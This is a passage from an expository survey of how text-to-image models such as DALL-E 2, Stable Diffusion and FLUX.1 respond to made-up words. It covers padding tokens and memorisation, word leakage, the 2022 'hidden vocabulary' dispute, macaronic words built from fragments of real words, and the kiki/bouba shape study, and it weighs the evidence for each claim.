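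Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was not among the six generators, fills the unused positions after the prompt with copies of the end token. Each copy comes after the whole prompt and can attend to all of it, so its vector is nearly identical to that of the real end token. If the prompt is only "bozuman", the start token and the word's three pieces take up four positions, and the other 73 hold the end token's vector or a near copy of it. Later versions pad differently. Stable Diffusion 2.1, for example, uses exclamation marks.

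*Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* examined the effect of these copies on 458 prompts for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces a training image almost exactly. The researchers set some vectors to zero or overwrote them, then compared the new picture with the usual one. They measured similarity with SSCD, a score for detecting copied images, and counted a value above 0.5 as a copy.

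| Vectors left in place, besides the start token | Similarity to the usual picture |
|---|---|
| Words, end token and copies, with only the end token set to zero | 0.95 |
| The end vector in every position | 0.49 |
| End token and copies, without the words | 0.42 |
| Words and end token, without the copies | 0.07 |
| Words only | 0.04 |

Removing the words left the picture fairly close to the original, but the words alone could not reproduce it. Deleting the real end token made almost no difference, because dozens of copies remained as padding. The researchers also swapped vectors between two prompts. Swapping only the end vector had no visible effect, but swapping the copies too changed the picture to match the other prompt. This would agree with Yi and colleagues' result if they also swapped the padding.

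The study presents its findings as a challenge to *Padding Tone*, which concluded that padding is unlikely to carry meaning when the text encoder is frozen. The disagreement is mostly about how widely that conclusion applies, because padding made of exclamation marks produces different vectors from padding made of end tokens, and *Padding Tone* did not test a generator from the Stable Diffusion 1 series.

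Memorised prompts are also a special case, and the similarity score measures whether the model copies a particular picture. Without the padding copies, the average CLIP-Score was 0.29, compared with 0.32 when only the real end token was missing, so the words and a single end token still produced images related to the prompt.

The copies seem to cause the memorisation. Replacing them with exclamation marks in version 1.4 lowered the similarity score to 0.14, and setting the end token to zero as well lowered it to 0.08. The two changes together reduced the CLIP-Score on 1,500 ordinary prompts only from 0.35 to 0.34. Stable Diffusion 2.1 rarely copies training images exactly, which the study attributes to its padding. That comparison is weaker evidence, because version 2.1 also has a different text encoder and its developers removed duplicate images from the training data.

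Because of the copies of the end token, Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws heavily on the kind of vector that CLIP's loss trained to match images. If a made-up word is associated with a picture in the shared space, that association could therefore carry over to the generator quite directly. However, the end vectors in the per-token output are not the same as the text embedding, because they have not gone through CLIP's final projection.

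### Leakage between words

One word in a prompt often affects how an image generator depicts another. In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) tested DALL-E 2 for this effect by writing prompts to provoke it and generating 12 images for each.

One test used 17 prompts that each contain a word or phrase with two meanings, and about 80% of the images showed both. "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium" produced both the animal and a wooden bat in 11 of 12 images. Most of the words have one dominant meaning, and both meanings appeared only when the context suggested the rarer one. "Bass" and "date" produced both without any context. More specific wording usually prevented the problem. For example, "a fruit bat" produced only the animal.

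In a second set of prompts, an adjective or noun also changed an object elsewhere in the sentence. "A fish and a gold ingot" produced a golden fish in all 12 images, and "a fish and an ingot" in none. Across six such pairs, the shared property appeared in 97.2% of images, compared with 15.2% for the control prompts. One object can also change another, as when "a zebra and a street" produced a pedestrian crossing. Across ten pairs of that kind, the effect appeared in 92.5% of images, compared with 6.6% for the controls.

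Leakage can occur even when the word is not in the prompt. Given "A tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site", DALL-E 2 drew both a crane (the bird) and a construction crane, although the prompt doesn't contain "crane". With "a bird and a construction site", the effect disappeared. This suggests that the system combines descriptions in a space of concepts before it draws, and that a concept can become active there without being named. A made-up word would have to activate a concept in this way, because it is not an established name for anything.

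Rassin and colleagues chose their prompts to show the problem, so the percentages don't indicate how often it happens in normal use. They could not inspect DALL-E 2 and left open whether the text encoder or the image decoder caused it.

*Follow the Flow* traced similar errors to the text encoder in FLUX.1. For the prompt "a pool by a table", the generator drew a billiard table when given only the vector for "pool". When "chair" replaced "table" in the prompt, it drew a swimming pool. The researchers collected 110 prompts whose intended meaning was clear but that the generator got wrong, partly by extending Rassin and colleagues' list. In 93% of cases, the ambiguous word's vector from the full prompt gave the wrong meaning, but encoding the word with only its modifiers gave the right one.

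The researchers used the same observation to fix the problem. For example, they encoded "standing zebra" separately and put its vectors in place of those from "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station". This stopped the generator from drawing a pedestrian crossing.

| Generator | Wrong meaning before | After restricting attention by region | After replacing the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
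| FLUX.1-schnell | 94% | 43% | 14% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 79% | 39% | 20% |

The middle column shows a competing method, RAG-Diffusion, which confines each item's attention to its own area of the picture. The starting rates are high because the researchers kept prompts on which generation had failed. On the same prompts, Google's closed model Nano-Banana got the meaning wrong in 26% of cases, rising to 42% when the ambiguous word came after the misleading one.

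CLIP can't make the "pool" error in the same place because its attention runs only backwards. The vector for "pool" is the same whether "table" or "chair" follows, so the two nouns can combine only in the vector for "table" or in later positions such as the end token. In DALL-E 2's golden fish example, "gold" also comes after "fish" in the prompt, so the two words probably combine in the embedding of the whole text. Ramesh and colleagues suspected that this embedding fails to tie attributes to their objects.

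The encoder represents relations between words only weakly, which is a defect for ordinary sentences but may help with made-up words. The pieces of a made-up word have no grammatical relation to each other, and some come from different languages, but a whole-text vector that largely ignores structure can still combine their content. This mixing also lets the rest of the prompt influence a made-up word, so the same string may give different pictures in different sentences.

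### Pictures from a point between two words

A made-up word's vector may lie between the vectors of real words. Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, measured what Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws from such in-between points. They chose common nouns that are easy to picture and formed 1,000 random pairs. For each noun they took the encoder's per-token output for "a photo of a ..." and mixed the two outputs of a pair:

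$$e=r\,e_A+(1-r)\,e_B$$

Here *r* is the weight of noun A, from 0.1 to 0.9. The two prompts in each pair differ only in the noun. Because CLIP's attention is one-way, the vectors before the noun are identical, so mixing changes only the vectors from the noun onwards, including the end token and all its copies.

The researchers generated ten images from each mixture and used CLIP to check which nouns they showed. An image counted as showing a noun if the cosine similarity between the two was above 0.15, the threshold that best separated images paired with their own prompts from images paired with unrelated prompts. A noun counted as present for the pair if at least two of the ten images showed it.

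| Weight of noun A | Pairs | A present | B present | Both in the same image, at least twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 15% | 100% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 112 | 41% | 100% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 116 | 95% | 91% | 62% |
| 0.7 | 125 | 100% | 47% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 113 | 100% | 27% | 26% |

At the midpoint, 62% of pairs gave at least two images that contained both nouns. The figure was 86% when also counting pairs that gave one noun in some images and the other in others. Over all weights, the two figures were 39% and 47%.

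Some mixtures put two things in one scene, such as a calf in a cave. Others merged them, so "armour" and "spider" gave an armoured spider. Matsuhira and colleagues suggest that scenes appear when the two things are often photographed together, and mergers when one noun can serve as an adjective. Ramesh and colleagues had seen similar blends in their decoder when they rotated from one CLIP image embedding to another. The pictures in between mixed the content and style of both.

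The 62% is a share of pairs, not images, and two images out of ten are enough for a pair to count. Only 116 of the 1,000 pairs had equal weights, so the sampling margin is about nine percentage points either way. The judge was a CLIP model of the same version that supplied the generator's text encoder. It could count an image as showing a spider because the image is shifted towards "spider" in CLIP's space, even if a person would not see one. Such false detections may partly explain why noun B was still "present" for 27% of pairs when it had only a tenth of the weight.

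Even so, the experiment makes it plausible that a made-up word can produce a meaningful picture without landing on the vector of a real word. The generator never saw these mixtures in training, yet it usually drew something recognisable from them, and the content shifted gradually with the weights. A made-up word that landed between "bird" and a related word would probably still produce a meaningful picture, and one that landed between two unrelated words could produce a mixture of both.

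The experiment doesn't show where CLIP's encoder places made-up words. Matsuhira and colleagues computed their points by arithmetic on finished vectors, while a made-up word has to pass through the tokeniser and the encoder's 12 layers. Joining pieces of two words in the input need not give the average of the two outputs, and the encoder might place the string far from both. To study nonwords, the researchers use a separate encoder trained to place each nonword near words that sound like it. For CLIP's own encoder, only tests on actual strings can show whether the pieces move the output towards the words they came from.

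## Made-up words assembled from pieces of real words

The dispute over made-up words began in May 2022. When a prompt called for writing in the picture, DALL-E 2 usually drew gibberish. Giannis Daras and Alexandros Dimakis, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, used some of this gibberish as prompts, and "apoploe vesrreaitais" produced images of birds. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, they argued that the drawn text was not random and that the model seemed to have developed its own vocabulary.

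### Gibberish typed back in as a prompt

Daras and Dimakis could only send prompts to DALL-E 2 and look at the pictures. Their method had three steps:

1. Ask for a picture with writing in it, such as "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles."
2. Read the letters off the picture by eye.
3. Enter those letters as a new prompt and see what the system draws.

| String | Prompt for the picture it came from | What it produced as a prompt |
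|---|---|---|
| Vicootes | farmers talking about vegetables | vegetables |
| Apoploe vesrreaitais | farmers talking about vegetables | birds |
| Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons | farmers talking about vegetables, repeated | bugs and pests in about half the images, otherwise mostly other animals |
| Wa ch zod ahaakes rea. | whales talking about food | seafood |

Some strings kept their subject in longer prompts. Asking for a cartoon "apoploe vesrreaitais" produced cartoon birds. In other styles the images still showed flying animals, though sometimes these were insects. When Daras and Dimakis joined the bird string and the bug string with the word "eating", some images showed birds eating bugs.

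They reported that some strings gave unrelated pictures when typed back in, and that finding a robust one took a lot of experimentation. The only success rate they gave was "about half," for the bug string. They looked for misspellings of ordinary words in other languages and found none.

They conjectured that these strings are adversarial examples for CLIP's text encoder, that is, inputs that trigger a response meant for something else. If so, the vector for "apoploe vesrreaitais" would lie close to the vector for "bird", but they did not measure the distance. They suggested that someone with access to CLIP's weights could search for absurd prompts directly.

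Daras and Dimakis made two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that a particular string reliably produces a particular kind of picture. The second is that the letters DALL-E 2 draws carry the meaning of the prompt. Their best string supports only the first claim, because it came from a picture of farmers talking about vegetables but produced pictures of birds. They suggested that the farmers were talking about birds that interfere with their vegetables. If a match can be that loose, a great many other results would also have counted as matches.

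### Objections from other researchers

Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, replied on Twitter that DALL-E 2 had no secret language, or at least that nobody had found one yet. Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don't Understand* recounts that Hilton added "3D render" to the bug string and got sea creatures and rocks, whereas a word for bugs should have given 3D renders of bugs. The test is limited evidence against a secret language, because the bug string had worked only half the time before and the bird string kept giving birds. Hilton's best guess was random chance. His second guess was that "apoploe vesrreaitais" looks like the two-part Latin name of a species, in which case its resemblance to a kind of word would matter more than any particular piece of it.

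Joscha Bach, an AI researcher, accepted that the bird string worked but thought it did not matter that the string came from a drawing. According to Bach (2022), DALL-E 2 draws different gibberish every time, and the strings are random. A random string can still point to a consistent region of the embedding space. CLIP's text encoder gives the same text the same vector on every run, so any string should produce similar pictures each time, and this consistency is not evidence of a vocabulary.

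Bach's account of how the picture arises is less accurate. Bach describes a system that starts from noise and moves towards the image with the highest measured similarity to the text. Programs that use CLIP's similarity scores to steer another generator work this way, but Ramesh and colleagues used a prior and a decoder in DALL-E 2 instead. The point about random strings still holds, because both kinds of system produce a picture for whatever vector they receive.

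Janelle Shane repeated the procedure on other subjects in AI Weirdness' *Reading tea leaves*. The results were mixed:

- A picture of a message in tea leaves contained "Te at Ecnge", which as a prompt gave cups of tea, tea growing in the mountains and one stork. Another attempt with tea leaves led to energy drinks or plates of food.
- A picture of marshmallow shapes from a breakfast cereal contained "crammmuts", which gave food every time, often in small round pieces.
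- In a picture listing common mammals, the label on a snail was "cnlomeno", which gave pieces of food and grand architecture.
- "Wltlttf", which came from an early neural network that invented names for paint colours, gave a crisp and identifiable set of images, although it had nothing to do with DALL-E 2.

The last result is the control that Daras and Dimakis lacked. If a string from an unrelated program also produces clear pictures, then clear pictures don't distinguish DALL-E 2's gibberish from random text. Shane still guessed that the text in DALL-E 2's pictures was not entirely random. Some of it garbles words from the prompt, such as "Commmals" in the picture of common mammals, and garbled words may produce pictures of the original subject. Shane called the tests neither systematic nor statistically significant.

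Rapha Gontijo Lopes, whom Analytics India Magazine's *When AI has a secret language* identifies as a research scientist at Google Brain, thought that the secret language was mostly an effect of the tokeniser. If so, it should be possible to build a working string on purpose. To test this, Lopes took the names of two groups of fish from Wikipedia, Actinopterygii and Placodermi, and prompted DALL-E 2 with "placoactin knunfidg". Lopes reported in a post, reproduced by ScienceAlert (2022), that the system consistently drew fish.

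This is better evidence than anything in the original paper, because Lopes chose the subject before seeing the pictures. But it is only one string, with no count of how many images matched. The first word joins the beginnings of the two names, but "knunfidg" has no obvious source in either. Actin is also a muscle protein, so those letters aren't specific to fish. Running each made-up word separately would have shown which one was responsible.

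Aaron Snoswell of Queensland University of Technology reviewed the dispute in The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language?*. He warned that the posted images were hand-picked from many outputs, and that hardly anyone had access to the system to check them. DALL-E 2 also generates an image for any prompt, even gibberish. Snoswell found the token explanation promising but incomplete, partly because deleting a single character from a gibberish word seemed to corrupt the images in very specific ways.

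That observation fits the token explanation well. Byte-pair encoding can split a whole word differently when one letter changes, as with "heron" and "herom", so deleting a letter can give the encoder a different set of pieces. Tokens alone do not as easily account for Snoswell's other reason, that the gibberish words did not necessarily combine into coherent scenes the way words of a real language would.

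### Swifts and weavers

Snoswell had noticed that "apoploe" resembles Apodidae, the scientific name of the swift family. In August 2022 Millière added that the string's first tokens are also the first tokens of the names of two bird families, Apodidae and Ploceidae (the weavers).

The letters "plo" come at the start of Ploceidae but in the middle of "apoploe". CLIP's tokeniser marks only the ends of words, so "plo" can be the same token in both places.

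Training could give such a piece a strong link to birds, because only captions that contain the piece train its row, and captions that name a bird family mostly accompany pictures of birds. Common English words such as "apology" and "apostle" also begin with "apo", but if they have their own tokens, they don't train the row for the shorter piece. A leftover piece that occurs mainly in rare names could therefore have a narrower meaning than its letters suggest. Nobody seems to have measured this for these pieces.

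The explanation depends on where one particular tokeniser splits the string. Shoemaker (2024), in *Verkettete Textualität*, ran the bird string through a version of GPT-3's tokeniser and got nine pieces: A, pop, loe, v, es, r, re, ait and ais. Neither "apo" nor "plo" is among them. A model using this split would have no shared token linking the string to swifts or weavers, though it might still respond to the string for some other reason. GPT-3's tokeniser also distinguishes capitals, unlike CLIP's, so the capital A may account for part of the difference.

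An explanation based on the shared first tokens also gives "vesrreaitais", the longer of the two words, no role. Prompting with "apoploe" alone, with "vesrreaitais" alone, and with "apoploe" followed by other gibberish would show how much of the effect comes from "apoploe".

*DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary*, a news item from 2022, describes a related suggestion that the bug string worked only half the time because its pieces occurred with bugs in half their training captions and with other animals in the rest. This is possible in principle, since DALL-E 2's prior samples its output at random and an ambiguous string can therefore lead to different subjects on different runs. However, no data supports the suggestion, and one could invent a similar explanation for any success rate.

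### A word for birds in four languages

Millière then used the idea to build words on purpose. He called one type macaronic, after a kind of verse that mixes languages. The example for birds takes its letters from four words:

| Language | Word for "birds" | Letters in "uccoisegeljaros" |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | uccelli | ucc |
| French | oiseaux | oise |
| German | Vögel | gel |
| Spanish | pájaros | jaros |

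The right-hand column shows which word each letter came from. The tokeniser may cut the string elsewhere.

CLIP connects the four source words through pictures, although the words look almost nothing alike and CLIP has no dictionary that lists them as translations. It learned from web captions in English and other languages. When an Italian caption and a German caption accompany similar photographs of birds, the training loss pushes the embeddings of both captions towards similar image embeddings, which also adjusts the embeddings of their tokens. The pieces of "uccelli" and "Vögel" can therefore acquire related meanings without ever appearing in the same caption.

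Why join four words when one fragment might do? Suppose, as a simplification, that the encoder only adds up the vectors of the pieces. Give each piece a vector of length 1 whose cosine with the direction for birds is 0.3. The rest of each vector points somewhere unrelated, at right angles to the rest of the others. In a sum of *n* such pieces the bird parts add up fully, and the unrelated parts partly cancel:

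$$\cos=\frac{0.3\,n}{\sqrt{(0.3\,n)^2+0.91\,n}}$$

One piece gives 0.30, two give 0.41 and four give 0.53. Four pieces that are each weakly linked to the same thing make a fairly strong link together, because they share a direction that pieces of unrelated words would not. The real encoder does much more than add, so these numbers only illustrate why agreement among the pieces matters.

The tokeniser also helps to explain why foreign words make good material for made-up words. It is more likely to split them than common English words, because much of the text used to build its merge list was probably English. Captions that contain foreign words therefore train the encoder on the pieces. Scientific names of animals should behave in the same way.

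The bird word doesn't fit the account perfectly, though. In "Vögel" the letters "gel" end the word, so the token containing the *l* has the end-of-word mark. In "uccoisegeljaros" the same letters are in the middle, so the token containing the *l* has no mark and must be a different token. The other three fragments could share tokens with their source words, because "jaros" ends both "pájaros" and the made-up word, and "ucc" and "oise" come before other letters in both. But they would share tokens only if the tokeniser cut the source words in the right places.

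### Strings that ignore the token boundaries

Some of Millière's macaronic words cut across the tokens of their source words and still produced images of the intended subject. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the token explanation, in which a piece of a word carries its meaning into the new word only if it remains the same token.

There are at least two ways a made-up word could still evoke its source words after breaking up some of their tokens. It can break one token of a source word and keep another, which may be enough. CLIP's text encoder can also represent roughly how an unfamiliar string looks, as Materzyńska and colleagues showed with nonsense strings. A made-up word that looks like a mixture of "oiseaux" and "uccelli" could then be encoded near them even if it shares no token with either.

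Millière also put macaronic words into English sentences in place of ordinary nouns. If the other words in the sentence describe a nest or a branch, a generator may draw a bird whatever the unknown word is. Rassin and colleagues got DALL-E 2 to draw cranes from context alone, without using the word "crane". The proper control would be the same sentence with a random string in the noun's place. Without it, the successes show that a made-up word is compatible with English grammar in a prompt, but they give little evidence of how much the word contributed to the picture.

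### The same strings in DALL-E mini

Millière tried some of the strings on DALL-E mini, a smaller, similarly named open model with a different design from OpenAI's system. Some produced the same subject in both models. Others produced unrelated subjects. A string that made DALL-E 2 draw butterflies produced mushrooms in DALL-E mini, and one for lizards produced houses.

DALL-E mini's tokeniser differs from CLIP's. Weights & Biases' *DALL-E Mini Explained* puts its text vocabulary at 50,264 entries, while CLIP's has 49,408. DALL-E mini's text encoder reads in both directions, so the vector for an early piece can depend on later ones. The developers trained the model on 15 million image-text pairs, compared with the 400 million OpenAI used for the original CLIP.

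The successes are more informative than the failures, because if a string works in two systems that split it differently, the effect can't depend entirely on one merge list. The two systems share the same general kind of data, captioned images from the web, in which the same letter fragments occur with the same kinds of things.

A failure could have several causes. DALL-E mini may have split the butterfly string into pieces with other associations, which would support the token explanation. Its training data may also have included too few captions in the source languages for it to learn anything about them, or it may generate worse images. Isolating the tokeniser's effect would require training two models on the same data with different merge lists.

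### How good the evidence is

Neither Millière nor Daras and Dimakis published success rates for their strings, apart from the "about half" for the bug string. Readers saw sample images for a few prompts and had to trust that they were typical. DALL-E 2 was closed, so outsiders could not inspect its vectors, and OpenAI could change the system at any time.

Counting would still have been possible, since Rassin and colleagues did it for the same closed system in the same year. For "A banker collecting dough", for example, nine of the 12 images showed both meanings of "dough". Even counts of this size give only rough estimates. If "about half" had meant six of 12 images, the true rate could reasonably lie anywhere between 25% and 75%.

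The most important missing figure is how often an arbitrary string produces a recognisable subject. Shane's one control suggests that this is common. If one random string in 20 consistently produced birds, someone who tried 30 strings would have a 79% chance of finding at least one bird string. The chance would be higher if fish, insects or vegetables also counted as a discovery. Daras and Dimakis did not say how many strings they tried.

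This objection is much weaker against the macaronic words and the fish test. Millière and Lopes chose a subject first and then built a string for it, so only one outcome counted as a success. An author could still try several combinations of fragments and show only the best one. But a handful of strings that produced their intended subjects are hard to explain by luck, unless many failures went unreported.

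### Three explanations

The people in this dispute proposed three explanations: shared tokens, nearness of the whole string to a real word in the shared space, and chance combined with selection. The first two can both be true, because shared tokens could cause the nearness. If DALL-E 2 draws a bird because of the CLIP embedding, that embedding must in some sense lie towards birds, whether or not the shared tokens put it there.

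Daras and Dimakis's conjecture is therefore hard to refute and doesn't explain much. It becomes a separate explanation only if the string gets close to "bird" through something other than its pieces, such as its spelling or general look. The string could also be close to "bird" by chance, since some random strings will be.

By chance alone, a made-up string should hit a broad subject more easily than a narrow one. Shane's strings kept producing food of some kind, and the bug string produced animals even when it missed the bugs. When Ramesh and colleagues rebuilt pictures from a small part of CLIP's image embedding, the first few components were enough to show that a scene contained food and perhaps a container, but showing the specific foods took many more. A string whose embedding points only roughly in the right direction could therefore get the broad category right, and the generator would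 fill in the details.

Even with full access, DALL-E 2 is a poor model for settling the question, because a prompt affects the image by several routes, including the caption's own tokens and the decoder's second text encoder. During training, Ramesh and colleagues left out the decoder's caption half of the time and the CLIP embedding only a tenth of the time, so the decoder had more practice relying on CLIP. Even so, measuring the distance between "apoploe vesrreaitais" and "bird" in CLIP would test only one of these routes.

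### An experiment that would separate them

Stable Diffusion 1.4 is better suited, because its weights and its tokeniser are public and CLIP is its only text encoder. One would fix a list of, say, 50 things that are easy to draw, and let a program build the strings, so that nobody can pick the ones that happen to work. There would be four groups of strings, with the program checking the tokens after it has joined each word:

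| Group | If shared tokens matter | If spelling alone is enough | If it is chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments of the right words that keep their tokens | mostly right | mostly right | rarely right |
| Fragments of the right words, with none of the original tokens left | rarely right | mostly right | rarely right |
| Tokens from words for unrelated things | rarely right | rarely right | rarely right |
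| Random letters | rarely right | rarely right | rarely right |

The second group is decisive. Millière's strings that cross token boundaries nearly fit it, but some may still share a token with their source words.

Judges who don't know the intended subject would then look at a fixed number of images for each string and pick one of the 50 names. Guessing would be right 2% of the time. In a group of 50 strings, luck would produce five or more correct answers only about three times in a thousand, so even a modest effect would be visible. One could also compute the cosine similarity between each string's embedding and the intended word's before generating any images. If that similarity predicted success equally well in every group, it would be the common explanation for success, and tokens would be only one way to produce it.

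No published study seems to have run this comparison. The closest in design is *Kiki or Bouba?* (2023), which tested CLIP and image generators on controlled sets of invented words. The words were built from letters that people associate with sharp or round shapes, as in "kiki" and "bouba". The study measured whether the "sharp" words led to sharper images on average and whether CLIP placed them closer to descriptions of sharp objects. The 2022 dispute lacked averages over constructed sets like these, but *Kiki or Bouba?* examined the sound of letters, not fragments of words.

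Matsuhira and colleagues' work on nonwords in Stable Diffusion, two years after the dispute, doesn't settle it either. They wanted pictures that match what people imagine when they hear a nonword, and people tend to think of similar-sounding words. They trained a separate encoder to place nonwords near those words, so their results can't show where CLIP's own encoder would place them.

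## Made-up words that only resemble a kind of word

Macaronic words contain pieces of real words for the thing they depict. Millière also tried what he called evocative words, which have no such pieces and only resemble some class of words. In the published examples, the pictures showed the kind of thing that words in that class refer to.

| String | What it looks like | What DALL-E 2 drew |
|---|---|---|
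| vacyloraxin, walbotricypofen | names of drugs | medicines |
| Woldenbüchel | a German place name | a German or Austrian village |
| Valtorigiano | an Italian place name | an old Italian town |
| Beaussoncour | a French place name | a historic French town |

Made-up names that resemble the two-part Latin names used in biology produced images of organisms in both DALL-E 2 and DALL-E mini. For "Beaussoncour", DALL-E 2 produced French towns, while DALL-E mini produced something like 17th-century French portraits.

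These strings give only coarse control, and Millière had no systematic way to build one for a chosen subject. An invented species name produces some organism, but the user can't choose which. Adding pieces of English to the Latin-looking names narrowed the choice in DALL-E 2:

| String | English source | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| watosus swimensis | water, swimming | aquatic animals |
| flyosus wingensis | flying, winged | flying insects |
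| scariosus ferocianensis | scary, ferocious | scorpions and other creepy-crawlies |
| cutiosus adorablensis | cute, adorable | cute mammals |

The English pieces seem to supply the property, and the Latin endings seem to indicate an animal. The prompt "swim" alone would probably produce people in a pool, so if "swimensis" produces sea creatures, the ending must contribute to the meaning. However, Millière did not test the parts separately and always used the two words of each name together.

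The boundary between these words and macaronic words is blurred. Millière suggests that DALL-E mini may have failed on some macaronic words because it responded to the kind of word they resembled. It drew houses for "voiscellpajaraux" (birds) and "eidelucertlagarzard" (lizards), and both the strings and the houses looked French. If so, DALL-E 2 responded to the pieces of the words, while DALL-E mini responded to their overall look. But this explanation was proposed after the results were known, so it needs a test on new strings.

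Some evocative words also contain real words or names, which the definition excludes. Büchel is a municipality in western Germany, "val" is Italian for a valley, and "cour" is French for a courtyard. The merge list determines whether the encoder receives these letters as separate tokens, so whether a made-up word contains a real one is a matter of degree.

### How an ending can stand for a class

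Millière proposes that this happens because certain letter combinations are typical of the words in a field. In CLIP, short tokens could carry this information, since the tokeniser probably splits most species names into pieces, and many of those names share endings such as "-ensis" and "-osus". A real species name and an invented one can end in the same token if the merges group the letters the same way.

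The captions that train such a token's row accompany pictures of many different organisms. Suppose again that the encoder only adds up rows. Give the picture of each species an embedding of length 1, with a component of 0.5 in a direction that all organisms share. The rest points in a direction peculiar to the species, at right angles to the rest of the others. The average over *N* species then has this cosine with the shared direction:

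$$\cos=\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.25+0.75/N}}$$

The value is 0.50 for one species, 0.76 for four and 0.99 for a hundred. A piece that occurs in a hundred species names would therefore point almost purely at "organism" and hardly at any one species. The invented Latin names behaved this way, reliably producing a living thing but no particular one. Everyday words that end in "-us", such as "bus" and "campus", need not weaken the link between "-us" and "organism" if they have their own tokens, as with "apology" and "apo".

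The layers above the table could also contribute, by responding to a run of short, Latin-looking pieces even if none means much alone. CLIP's knowledge of how words look in pictures may help too. Work on language models suggests both routes are possible. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) altered input text in controlled ways and traced models' knowledge of letters to two groups of cues. One group comes from the tokeniser, through its merge rules and the spelling constraints within words. The other does not depend on the tokeniser and includes the meanings that go with parts of words. Those models learned from text alone, so the result applies to CLIP only by analogy.

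### Measuring consistency

In 2022, users of image generators noticed that the nonsense word "crungus" kept producing the same sort of creature. Fraser (2026), in *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, proposed that this happens because parts of the word recall other words: "cr-" as in "crush", "-ung-" as in "fungus" and "dungeon", and "-us" as in Latin names. Linguists call a sound cluster that suggests a similar meaning across words a phonestheme.

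Fraser tested the idea by joining ten openings (such as cr-, sn- and gl-), ten middles (such as -udge- and -oom-) and eight endings (such as -oid, -ix and -us) into 200 invented words. Stable Diffusion 1.5 made 16 images for each word, using the prompt "a" followed by the word. Each word's score is the share of its images whose nearest neighbour, among all 5,664 images in the experiment, came from the same word. Fraser measured nearness with CLIP's image encoder.

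| Strings | Number | Mean score | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from English sound clusters | 200 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Random but pronounceable, such as "diwoz" | 100 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Random consonants, such as "nkblq" | 50 | 0.14 | 0 |
| "Crungus", "goblin", "fungus", "mushroom" | 4 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

If images had random neighbours, the score would be about 0.003, since each image shares its word with only 15 of the other 5,663. Even the random strings scored far above that on average. This supports Bach's point that an arbitrary string can lead to a consistent kind of picture, although more than half of the consonant strings scored close to zero.

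The gap between 0.37 and 0.21 is too large to be chance. Fraser attributes it to the sound clusters, as the only systematic difference between the two groups, but there are at least two others. The invented words had five to nine letters, while the random ones had three to five. More importantly, about a quarter of the hundred possible combinations of an opening and a middle are English words, such as "sloth", "skunk" and "gloom". Fraser removed a string only if the whole of it was a dictionary word, so many of the 200 probably began with a complete real word, which makes them closer to "swimensis" than to "vacyloraxin".

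Seven of the 200 words got a perfect score. Fraser rejected four of them because of their links to real words. "Skogum", for example, gave forests, and "skog" is Swedish for "forest". Three remained:

- "snudgeoid" gave humanoid robots
- "crashax" gave off-road buggies
- "broomix" gave cartoon characters in the style of *Asterix*.

Fraser rejected "crashor" for containing "crash" and "groomus" for containing "groom", and the same rule should exclude "crashax" and "broomix". Only "snudgeoid" mostly avoids this problem.

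The endings do not quite behave as the theory predicts either. Fraser calls "-ix" arguably the strongest cluster, citing "broomix", but words ending in "-ix" had the lowest average score of the eight endings, 0.30. Words ending in "-ling", "-us" and "-oid" had the highest, at about 0.45. These endings suggest creatures or robots, which are easy to draw, so the ranking fits the idea that an ending can call up a class of things. But the score only measures whether a word's pictures resemble each other, not whether they show what the sounds should suggest, and each word was interpreted only after its pictures were made.

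### Letters and shapes

The best-measured case involves shape, a much simpler property than "medicine" or "village". When people see a jagged figure and a rounded one and are asked which is "kiki" and which is "bouba", nearly all call the jagged one "kiki". The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler described the effect in 1929, using the words "takete" and "maluma".

In *Kiki or Bouba?*, Morris Alper and Hadar Averbuch-Elor asked whether CLIP and Stable Diffusion make the same link from spelling alone. They sorted letters into a sharp set and a round set, based on the sounds the letters stand for. The sharp set had the consonants p, t, k, s, h and x and the vowels e and i. The round set had the consonants b, d, g, m, n and l and the vowels o and u. Both sets also included the vowel a. Every made-up word has three syllables of one consonant and one vowel, and the third repeats the first, as in "kitaki"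 and "bodubo". With six consonants and three vowels, each set gives 18 syllables and 18 × 18 = 324 words, or 648 in all.

The test then needs a direction in CLIP's shared space that runs from round to sharp. Alper and Averbuch-Elor chose ten adjectives for each end, such as "spiky" and "jagged" against "plump" and "curved", put each into the prompt "a 3D rendering of a ... object" and encoded it. Write *v̂* for an embedding rescaled to length 1. The direction *w* and the score *γ* of a made-up word *p* are

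$$w=\sum_{a\,\in\,\mathrm{sharp}}\hat v_a-\sum_{a\,\in\,\mathrm{round}}\hat v_a,\qquad \gamma_p=\hat v_p\cdot\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

The subtraction removes what all twenty prompts share, such as the words "3D rendering", and leaves mainly the difference between the two groups. A higher score means the word lies further towards the sharp end.

For CLIP, *v<sub>p</sub>* is the text embedding of "a 3D rendering of a kitaki shaped object". For Stable Diffusion, it is the average embedding of 50 images generated from that prompt. The researchers reported the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sharp word scores higher than a randomly chosen round one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.50, and perfect separation gives 1.

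| Model | What it learned from | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenCLIP's ViT-H version) | images and captions | 0.77 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | images and captions | 0.74 |
| DeepFloyd | images and captions | 0.63 |
| GALIP | images and captions | 0.62 |
| Kandinsky | images and captions | 0.59 |
| MPNet, a text encoder | text only | 0.76 |
| DistilRoBERTa, a text encoder | text only | 0.74 |
| MiniLM and ALBERT, smaller text encoders | text only | 0.53 and 0.50 |

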